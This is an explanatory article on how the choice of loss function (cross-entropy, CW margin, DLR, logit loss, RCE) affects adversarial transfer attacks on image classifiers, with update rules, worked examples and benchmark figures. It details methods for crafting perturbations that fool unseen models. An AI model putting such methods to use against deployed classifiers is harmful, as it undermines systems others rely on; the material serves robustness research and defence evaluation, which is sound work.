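# The choice of loss function in transfer attacks: training loss, attack goal and success on unseen models

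## What is a transfer attack, and where does its loss function enter?

A transfer attack is a way to make a machine-learning model err without any access to that model. The attacker takes a second model that does the same job and that the attacker can inspect, computes a small change to an input that makes this second model fail, and gives the altered input to the first model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. It looks like the original to a person, but a model labels it wrongly. Researchers have studied transfer attacks mostly on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list.

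The surrogate model is the one the attacker can inspect, and the victim model is the unseen one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses these names. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the victim the "target model", which can be confusing because "target" also means the label an attacker wants.

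Transfer is possible because different models tend to err on the same altered inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested this on two networks that read handwritten digits, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples to resist them. Examples computed on the normal network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the normal one, so it matters which model serves as the surrogate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data.

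Their report also gives the strict form of the threat model, "black box without probing". The attacker knows little or nothing about the victim and may not send it trial inputs, so they can't adjust the attack based on its outputs. The attacker has full access to the surrogate's architecture and weights, which is called the white-box setting. All feedback therefore comes from the surrogate, and the attacker has to make every choice, including the loss function, before sending the victim any input.

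A perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change an image. Digital images store each pixel's red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 16/255 lets each number change by at most 16, about 6% of the range. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the budget at 16 or below in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

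The attack goal is a yes-or-no outcome. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the specific label that the attacker chose beforehand. These goals differ greatly on ImageNet, the large photograph collection with 1,000 classes that most of this research uses. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the victim mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found such mistakes uninteresting, so they added a targeted attack that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

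### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy, the loss with which engineers usually train classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to a label y. Written in logits, it has two parts:

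J(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Take a classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat, before and after a small perturbation. The numbers are invented.

| Class | Logit (clean) | Probability | Cross-entropy | Logit (perturbed) | Probability | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
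| fox | 0.0 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

An untargeted attacker tries to make the cross-entropy for "cat" large. The perturbation has raised it from 0.41 to 0.70, but the label is still "cat", so the attack has not yet succeeded. If a further push brings the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.0, the loss rises only to 0.86, but the label flips to "dog" and the attack succeeds. An attacker who wanted "fox" would try to make the cross-entropy for "fox" small. That loss has fallen, as intended, but the attack has failed because the label is not "fox".

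### Three update rules and the place of the loss

To raise the loss, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel value. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains these rates of change, and backpropagation computes it efficiently. An attack uses backpropagation as training does, except that it adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

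x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A perturbation η then changes the loss by the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. If no entry can exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when each pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient sign. Each contribution is tiny, but an image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, and their contributions all increase the loss. In one demonstration, changing each value by about one brightness level changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

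A straight line is a poor guide over a long step. The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced as the "basic iterative method", starts at x₀ = x and recomputes the gradient after each of many short steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. They used α = 1 level and, for a budget of 16, 20 steps. Later work more often divides the budget evenly into ten steps of 1.6 levels. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and the chosen label replaces y, so the attack lowers the loss for that label.

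I-FGSM almost always succeeds on the surrogate but transfers badly. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed untargeted perturbations on the network Inception-v3 and applied them to the related Inception-v4. Inception-v4 misclassified 28.2% of the images perturbed with one-step FGSM and 22.8% of those perturbed with I-FGSM. On Inception-v3 itself, the rates were 72.3% for FGSM and 100% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell as they increased the number of steps from one to ten. They describe this as overfitting, because the attack comes to rely on features of the loss surface that are specific to one model.

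Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. Starting from g₀ = 0, the attack keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) }

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a few steps with large gradients from dominating the running total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. At μ = 0 the rule reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1, where transfer peaked in the paper's tests, every past gradient keeps its full weight. Success on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, with no drop in success on the surrogate. The paper suggests that the steadier direction may make the attack depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities, or may simply make the overall perturbation larger within the same cap.

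In all three rules, the loss enters only as J, the function whose gradient the attacker takes. The attacker can replace J with another differentiable function without changing the budget, step size, momentum or clipping. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) observe in *On Success and Simplicity* that most attacks of this simple kind have used cross-entropy as J. Because FGSM and I-FGSM use only the sign of the gradient, multiplying the loss by ten changes none of their steps. The same is true of MI-FGSM because it normalises the gradient. A new loss can therefore change these attacks only by changing the pattern of the gradient across the pixels.

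Later experiments usually add two techniques. Input diversity (DI), introduced in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), randomly resizes and pads the image with some probability at each step before computing the gradient. The translation-invariant method (TI), introduced in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019), smooths the gradient with a small averaging kernel, which approximates an attack on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. Both leave the loss J unchanged. Neither always improves transfer. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI's resizing can harm transfer when the surrogate is a hardened model.

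### Attack success rate and the usual test bed

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that the victim labels wrongly. For targeted attacks, only images that the victim gives the chosen label count as successes. Gu and colleagues define a different measure, the "fooling rate": among the examples that fool the surrogate, the share that also fool the victim. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 perturbed images fool the surrogate, 400 of those also fool the victim, and 40 others fool only the victim. The attack success rate is then 44% (440/1,000) and the fooling rate is 50% (400/800).

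Gu and colleagues also describe the interest class rank, which is the position of the true label (or, in a targeted attack, the chosen label) in the victim model's ranking of classes after the attack. Unlike a yes-or-no count of successes, this measure shows partial progress, such as a chosen label rising from 600th place to second.

Settings also affect the figures. Xie and colleagues ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM between the same two Inception networks as the momentum paper and got success rates of 14.8% and 36.6%, compared with 22.8% and 48.8% in that paper. They used a budget of 15, more and shorter steps, and different images. The attacks ranked the same, but a common test bed would be useful because the set-up alone changed the results by eight and twelve points, as much as many of the gains reported for new methods.

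Transfer attacks are usually tested on the development set of 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images from a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. The organisers wanted images on which nobody could have tuned a method, so they gathered ones that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Each image comes with its true label and a target label for targeted attacks. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging adversarial images with human viewers, notes that some of the images carry watermarks or other modifications.

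Wang and colleagues use these images in a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Their surrogate, unless they state otherwise, is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The budget is 16/255 and the step 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which converge far more slowly. The victims include other convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and several defended models. For the three update rules with cross-entropy, the untargeted success rates in percent are:

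| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |

The 2017 pattern reappears with a different surrogate. Iteration perfects the attack on the surrogate but weakens it on other models, and momentum more than recovers the lost success. In the last column, three attacks of very different strength score within a point of one another on the adversarially trained model, probably because it mislabels many of these images even without a perturbation. The formula counts such errors as successes. The momentum and DI papers avoided this by using only images that every tested network labels correctly when clean.

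### Two substitutions

The attacker wants a perturbation δ for which the victim mislabels x + δ, but computes a δ that makes the loss J large on the surrogate. The attacker uses a surrogate because they cannot see inside the victim model, and uses a smooth loss mainly because the yes-or-no goal of a wrong label has no useful gradient.

Papers on transfer use "surrogate" for the stand-in model, while in learning theory a "surrogate loss" is a smooth function that replaces a count of errors. Dong, Liao and colleagues also call adversarial attacks themselves "an important surrogate" for testing robustness. From here on, "surrogate" always means the model, and "attack loss" means the function that the attacker optimises.

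In the benchmark, nearly all failures of untargeted attacks occur when the perturbations are transferred from the surrogate to the unseen model. Ten steps of I-FGSM on cross-entropy make the surrogate, ResNet-50, mislabel 99.6% of the images, so the smooth loss almost always achieves the yes-or-no goal there. The same perturbations succeed on the vision transformer for only 7.5%. The attacker can't adjust the perturbations at that stage, but the attack loss can still affect whether they transfer, because many different perturbations within the budget fool the surrogate and the loss helps determine which one the attack finds.

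## Why do attackers maximise the training loss instead of the attack goal?

An untargeted attacker wants a perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes the surrogate's label wrong. Written as a function to maximise, the goal is

G(δ) = 1 if argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise

where argmax stands for the class with the highest logit. Learning theorists call this function the 0-1 loss. It is a step function, and gradient methods can do nothing with it. Suppose the logit for "cat" leads by some small amount. Logits vary continuously with the pixels, so a small enough change to the image leaves "cat" in the lead and G at 0. All rates of change at that image are therefore zero. The same holds at any image with a wrong label, where G stays at 1. G changes only where two logits tie for first place, and there it jumps, so it has no gradient at all.

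In the earlier cat example, the first perturbation cut the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 1.0 to 0.2, but G stayed at 0. FGSM applied to G would take the sign of zero at every pixel and return the original photograph.

An attacker can also search without gradients. Square Attack tries random changes and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep, because the yes-or-no outcome rarely distinguishes a helpful change from a useless one. Croce and Hein (2020) tested it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. On an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 5,000 trials per image left 53.1% of the images correctly classified, while a 100-step gradient attack on cross-entropy left 44.8%. Square Attack did better on a similar model for handwritten digits, leaving 88.6% correct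 compared with 90.6% for the gradient attack.

### How cross-entropy became the default

Attacks used cross-entropy before FGSM. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an early attack by Szegedy and colleagues that looked for the smallest change producing a chosen label. A solver could not handle the condition "the model gives this label" directly, so the attack minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss, commonly cross-entropy.

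FGSM then tied the choice of loss to the method, because Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the network's training cost as linear. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), where "surrogate" refers to the loss, describes FGSM as replacing an impractical 0-1 loss with cross-entropy.

Maximising the training loss is also convenient, because anyone who has trained a classifier can reuse the code that computes and backpropagates cross-entropy in an attack.

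Adversarial training gave researchers another reason to keep the same loss. The usual formula for this defence contains an attack:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is an iterative attack on cross-entropy, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting examples. Ideally, the attack would maximise the classification error itself and training would minimise it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this cannot be implemented in practice because the error is discontinuous. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces the widespread use of cross-entropy for both the attack and training to an influential paper by Madry and colleagues.

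The habit of maximising the training loss persists in work on transfer. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's objective as the classifier's loss, typically cross-entropy, and changes only the set of surrogate models. Gu and colleagues also treat cross-entropy as the standard loss and others as departures from it.

There is a good mathematical reason to train with cross-entropy, but Robey and colleagues argue that it doesn't carry over to attacks. Cross-entropy (using natural logarithms) divided by log 2 is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so if training brings the average cross-entropy down to 0.07, the error rate on those images can't exceed about 10%. An attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy instead, and raising an upper bound on the error does not force the error to rise. Robey and colleagues conclude that the defender should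 minimise an upper bound on the error, while the attacker should maximise the error itself or a lower bound on it.

### How loosely cross-entropy tracks an error

Two short arguments show how much we can infer about the label from a cross-entropy value. Let p_y be the probability of the true class among K classes.

If the predicted label is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as large as p_y. The two can't add up to more than 1, so p_y is at most 1/2 and cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A cross-entropy below log 2 therefore guarantees a correct label. If the label is correct, p_y is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it is at least 1/K and cross-entropy is at most log K. A cross-entropy above log K therefore guarantees an error. When cross-entropy is strictly between log 2 and log K, the label can be right or wrong.

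| Number of classes | Lower threshold, log 2 | Upper threshold, log K | True-class probabilities that leave the label open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | none |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 0.001 to 0.50 |

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss determines whether the model misclassifies the input, because the true class ranks first only while its probability is above 50%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a high loss doesn't guarantee an error, since the true class can fall to a probability of just over 0.1% and still rank first if the other classes share the rest almost evenly.

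An attacker who ranks perturbations by cross-entropy can therefore choose the wrong one. Suppose that two perturbations of the same image give these probabilities, with the true class first:

| | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.92 | correct |
| Perturbation B | 0.45, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | wrong |

Perturbation A lowers the true class's probability more than perturbation B does, so it has the higher loss, and the attacker keeps A and discards B. But A splits the probability it removes between two rival classes, and neither overtakes the true class. B would have succeeded because it moves all the probability it removes to one rival.

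Robey and colleagues give a general version of this counterexample with two perturbations. The first leaves all K class probabilities almost equal, with the true class barely ahead, so the prediction is still correct, and the loss approaches log K as the differences shrink. The second splits nearly all the probability between the true class and a rival that is barely ahead, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss approaches only log 2. Their claim that cross-entropy can grow arbitrarily large without an error holds only if the number of classes also grows, because the loss on a correct prediction can't exceed log K.

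How often this happens depends on how far the attack can move the surrogate. If the attack can push the true class's probability well below 1/K, the ambiguous range hardly matters. The near-perfect success of I-FGSM on undefended surrogates suggests that the range usually doesn't matter there. It can matter more on hardened models, where the same budget may be only just enough to change the label.

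### The CW loss

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to compare the true class with its strongest rival. The CW loss, which takes its name from Carlini and Wagner, does this with logits. In its untargeted form the attacker maximises

CW(x, y) = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y

This is the margin of the true class with its sign reversed. It is negative while the true class leads and positive once another class overtakes it, so except in exact ties, its sign shows whether the attack succeeded. In the cat example, it rises from −1.0 to −0.2 and then to +0.1, when the label becomes "dog". It also ranks the two perturbations above correctly. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities, so A scores log(0.35/0.40) = −0.13 and B scores log(0.55/0.45) = +0.20.

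The original form was for targeted attacks, which minimise

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

for a chosen label t. With κ = 0, the loss reaches its floor as soon as the chosen label leads, and the attack has no reason to push further. A larger κ asks for a bigger lead. Carlini and Wagner used this setting to make high-confidence examples for a transfer test against a defended network.

Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the untargeted CW loss is equivalent to pursuing the attack goal. If the maximum loss within the budget is positive, the perturbation that reaches it is an adversarial example; otherwise, the budget contains none. This guarantee applies to the global maximum, but a gradient attack on a deep network may stop at a lower local maximum.

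Cross-entropy and the CW loss are still close relatives. Cross-entropy can be rewritten as log(1 + Σᵢ≠ᵧ exp(zᵢ − z_y)). If m is the value of the CW loss, the largest term in that sum is exp(m), and there are K − 1 terms. Hence

log(1 + eᵐ) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)eᵐ)

At m = 0, where the label changes, the two ends are again log 2 and log K. They never differ by more than log(K − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten classes. Once an attack has produced a lead of many logits, the loss is high at both ends.

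### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner arrived at this loss by trying seven objectives on the same task. They ran targeted attacks on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and looked for the smallest change that produced the chosen label, with no fixed limit on its size. The attack minimised the size of the change plus c times the objective, and searched for the best weight c in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. The table gives their results for targets drawn at random from the wrong labels, with one of three methods for keeping pixel values in range. Size is the mean Euclidean (L₂) length of the change over successful attacks.

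| Objective | Success rate | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Margin between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Margin between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

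Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed a change about 25% larger than the logit margin did. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven objectives, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that three others failed on around half of the images. Those three have small average changes partly because the averages leave out the images on which they failed.

The paper explains the weakness of cross-entropy through the weight c. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a very large c to start moving. A few steps later the same c is far too large, and the attack moves quickly towards the label regardless of how much it changes the image.

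That explanation doesn't apply to FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, which have a fixed budget and no constant c, and which discard the overall scale of the gradient. The fifth objective also makes it harder to conclude that logarithmic losses are worse in general. Its printed formula mistakenly takes the logarithm of a negative number, but the objective appears to be closely related to cross-entropy for the target label. Its result was within about 3% of the logit margin's.

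### White-box tests on defended models

Later comparisons used settings closer to those of transfer attacks, with a fixed budget and steps along the gradient sign. Most used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM, often with a random starting point. They usually measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, so lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

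Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well on most models, though the margin loss did slightly better in some cases. Croce and Hein found a larger difference across 43 defended models. With the best of their standard PGD settings, robust accuracy averaged 54.8% for cross-entropy and 50.4% for the CW loss.

Part of the difference comes from computer arithmetic. When a model gives the true class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Taking the gradient's sign to discard its scale doesn't help then, because the sign of zero is zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on one defended CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the labels it predicts. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and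 PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more effective. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes the same failure in Carlini and Wagner's attack when its objective uses probabilities or cross-entropy, and recommends logits because they change roughly linearly as the attack changes the input.

The CW loss depends on the scale of the logits too, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it as well. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

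DLR(x, y) = (maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every logit by ten does not change this ratio. With the DLR loss, average robust accuracy in the PGD test was 50.5%, almost the same as with the CW loss. On individual models, however, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein built both cross-entropy and DLR into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for testing defences.

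The losses differ more on some models than on others, which averages don't show. The next table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of their CIFAR-10 models, each named after the defence's authors or first author. All the attacks use Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The last column comes from a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine labels in turn |
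|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 44.3 |
| Carmon | 89.7 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 37.5 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 44.5 | 41.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have concluded that the last model resisted nearly all attacks, but DLR defeated it almost completely. On the first model, cross-entropy was stronger than untargeted DLR, even though DLR had five random restarts and cross-entropy had one run. The choice of loss mattered most for defences that spoil the gradient of cross-entropy. Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between losses for models trained to resist perturbations measured by Euclidean length. Cross-entropy did best in all nine of their tests on defences that add randomness to the classifier.

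Aiming at each wrong label separately helps for another reason, which Gowal and colleagues illustrate with a toy classifier that has a one-dimensional input and three classes. Moving the input right strengthens one wrong class, but not enough to overtake the true class within the budget. Moving it left strengthens the other wrong class enough to overtake. The margin loss rises in both directions, so an attack that starts on the right keeps moving right and fails. With two random starts, the margin-loss attack succeeds 75% of the time. Their method, MultiTargeted, maximises zₜ − z_y for each wrong label t in turn and always succeeds in this example.

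MultiTargeted provably finds the best perturbation for any linear model if the set of allowed perturbations is convex and the attack is run once per wrong label. On real networks the gains were small. With equal computation, it reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD tuned over both losses. On an MNIST model, PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

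Robey and colleagues developed a similar attack, BETA, from their argument about objectives. On nine leading defended models, 30 steps of BETA for each wrong label came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack. Targeted DLR with 30 steps also came within 0.2 points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from treating the labels separately.

They also tested whether the mismatch harms adversarial training. Replacing cross-entropy prevented a late decline in robust accuracy but didn't raise its peak. A network trained against ten-step PGD on cross-entropy peaked at 45.9% and fell to 39.5% by the end of training, while one trained against BETA peaked at 45.2% and ended at 45.0%.

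No loss in these tests was best in every case. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) starts from this observation and treats the loss as a setting to tune, like the step size. One of its attacks uses cross-entropy for the first half of its steps and the CW loss for the second half.

### A match on the surrogate is not a match on the victim

All of these comparisons measure success on the model that supplies the gradients. In a transfer attack, that model is only a surrogate for the victim. Let CWₛ and CWᵥ be the CW loss on the surrogate and the victim. The attacker needs CWᵥ to be positive but can compute only CWₛ. A positive CWₛ means that the surrogate misclassifies the input, but CWᵥ can still be negative.

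In an invented example, one perturbation gives CWₛ = 6.0 and CWᵥ = −0.5, and another gives CWₛ = 2.0 and CWᵥ = +0.4. Both fool the surrogate, but only the second fools the victim. An attacker who maximises the CW loss on the surrogate keeps the first, and cannot find out that it fails on the victim before sending it.

White-box results are limited evidence about transfer. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM with cross-entropy already fooled the undefended surrogate almost every time, so a loss that matched the goal perfectly could hardly have raised the success rate there. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) criticise both cross-entropy and the CW loss for favouring fooling the surrogate quickly over pushing its prediction far from the true class. By that standard, the CW loss gains nothing from having a sign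 that shows exactly whether the surrogate is fooled. How closely a loss matches the attack goal on the surrogate does not determine whether its perturbations fool the victim.

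## In which direction does each loss push the surrogate's outputs?

Every loss considered so far depends on the image only through the surrogate's logits. The chain rule therefore splits its gradient into two parts:

∇ₓJ = Σᵢ (∂J/∂zᵢ) · ∇ₓzᵢ

The surrogate determines ∇ₓzᵢ, the direction in pixel space that raises the logit of class i fastest. The loss determines only the weight ∂J/∂zᵢ given to each direction. An attacker who maximises J tries to raise the logits of classes with positive weights and lower the logits of classes with negative weights. Together, the weights form the gradient on the logits. Two losses that give the same weights at every step produce the same attack.

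### The weights for each loss

Cross-entropy is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the probability pᵢ. The first term adds −1 for the true class, so the derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for each wrong class. An attack that increases this loss therefore lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others, with the strongest push on the wrong classes to which the surrogate already assigns high probability.

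The attack towards the least likely class, ℓ, lowers the cross-entropy for that class, which is the same as raising the logarithm of its probability. The weight is 1 − p_ℓ on ℓ and −pᵢ on every other class, so the attack lowers the outputs for both the true class and its close rivals.

The CW loss contains only two logits at a time, so its weights are +1 on the highest-scoring wrong class, −1 on the true class and 0 on every other class.

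The logit loss of Zhao and colleagues is even simpler. They designed it for targeted attacks, in which the attacker minimises −zₜ for the chosen label t. The untargeted version maximises −z_y, which gives the true class a weight of −1 and all others a weight of 0.

The relative cross-entropy (RCE) of Zhang and colleagues subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes from the cross-entropy for the true class:

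RCE(x, y) = J(x, y) − (1/K) Σₖ J(x, k)

Averaged over all classes k, the cross-entropy weights on class i come to pᵢ − 1/K. Subtracting this from the ordinary cross-entropy weights cancels pᵢ and leaves 1/K on each wrong class and 1/K − 1 on the true class. RCE therefore raises all wrong classes equally, however likely they are. (*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2019 paper, uses the same abbreviation for "relativistic cross-entropy", a different loss that compares the perturbed image's logits with those of the clean image.)

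| Attack loss | Weight on the true class | Weight on a wrong class i |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | p_y − 1 | pᵢ |
| Cross-entropy, towards least likely class | −p_y | 1 − pᵢ if least likely, otherwise −pᵢ |
| CW | −1 | 1 if strongest rival, otherwise 0 |
| Logit loss | −1 | 0 |
| RCE | 1/K − 1 | 1/K |

In a targeted attack, the chosen label replaces the true one and the signs reverse. Cross-entropy raises the chosen class's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their classes' probabilities. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) traces this gradient back to the features from which the last layer computes the logits. Cross-entropy moves these features towards the last layer's weights for the chosen class and away from its weights for the other classes.

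A small rearrangement makes the untargeted losses easier to compare. Let qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_y), which is class i's share of the probability that the true class does not have. The cross-entropy weights are then

(1 − p_y) × ( −1 on the true class, +qᵢ on each wrong class )

Apart from the factor in front, cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit by one unit and divides that unit among the wrong classes' logits according to their shares qᵢ. The CW loss adds the whole unit to the highest wrong logit, RCE divides it evenly, and the logit loss raises none of the wrong logits. The shares depend only on how the wrong classes compare with one another, so the true class's lead affects the size of the cross-entropy gradient but not its direction.

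### Why the size of the gradient drops out

FGSM and I-FGSM use only the gradient's sign, so multiplying a loss by a positive constant changes none of their steps. Zhang and colleagues apply this to the logit gradient. If one loss's logit gradient is a positive multiple of another's, both losses move every pixel in the same way, even if the multiple differs from step to step. For example, if the true class's probability falls from 0.99 at one step to 0.01 at a later one, the factor 1 − p_y grows from 0.01 to 0.99, but I-FGSM moves the pixels by the same α both times.

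MI-FGSM adds up gradients from different steps, but it normalises each one first, so both steps count equally there too.

The size of the gradient still matters in some cases. If a gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its direction is lost too. If an attacker adds up gradients from several surrogates before taking the sign, surrogates with larger gradients have more influence on the result. In targeted attacks the factor is 1 − pₜ, and a common explanation for cross-entropy's poor results there is that this factor shrinks.

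### An example with three classes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate these directions with an image of class A whose logits for classes A, B and C are 1, 0.2 and −1.2. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. B is the strongest rival and C the least likely class. The weights, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Attack loss | A (true) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
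| Cross-entropy, towards C | −0.64 | −0.29 | 0.93 |
| CW | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RCE | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Logit loss | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three logits add up to zero, which Zhang and colleagues found to be nearly true of real classifiers too. All such points lie on a plane with three regions, one for each predicted label. The image starts in region A, close to the border with B.

The CW gradient is perpendicular to that border, so following it is the shortest route into region B. The RCE gradient points directly away from class A, whose direction on the plane is (2, −1, −1), so it raises B and C equally wherever the image is. The cross-entropy gradient lies between them, about 11 degrees from the CW gradient and 19 degrees from the RCE gradient.

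If the attacker could move the logits freely along these initial directions, the label would change after a distance of 0.57 with CW, 0.58 with cross-entropy and 0.65 with RCE. However, after a distance of 2, class A would be in last place with RCE but still in second place with CW and cross-entropy. The attack towards C would need a distance of 1.63 to change the label.

Zhang and colleagues therefore complain that CW and cross-entropy favor speed. They confirm that RCE is slower at first. In the earliest iterations of an attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, cross-entropy did better, especially in success rate.

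They also measured how the surrogate itself classified the attacked images. The attacks ran on ResNet-50 for 20 steps of 4/255 with a budget of 16/255. In the table, rank 1 is the most likely of 1,000 classes, and the last column gives the new label's average rank before the attack.

| Attack loss | Success rate | True class's rank after the attack | New label's rank before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
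| CW | 100.0% | 391 | 21 |
| Cross-entropy | 100.0% | 753 | 160 |
| Cross-entropy, towards least likely class | 99.2% | 491 | 889 |
| RCE | 100.0% | 1,000 | 571 |

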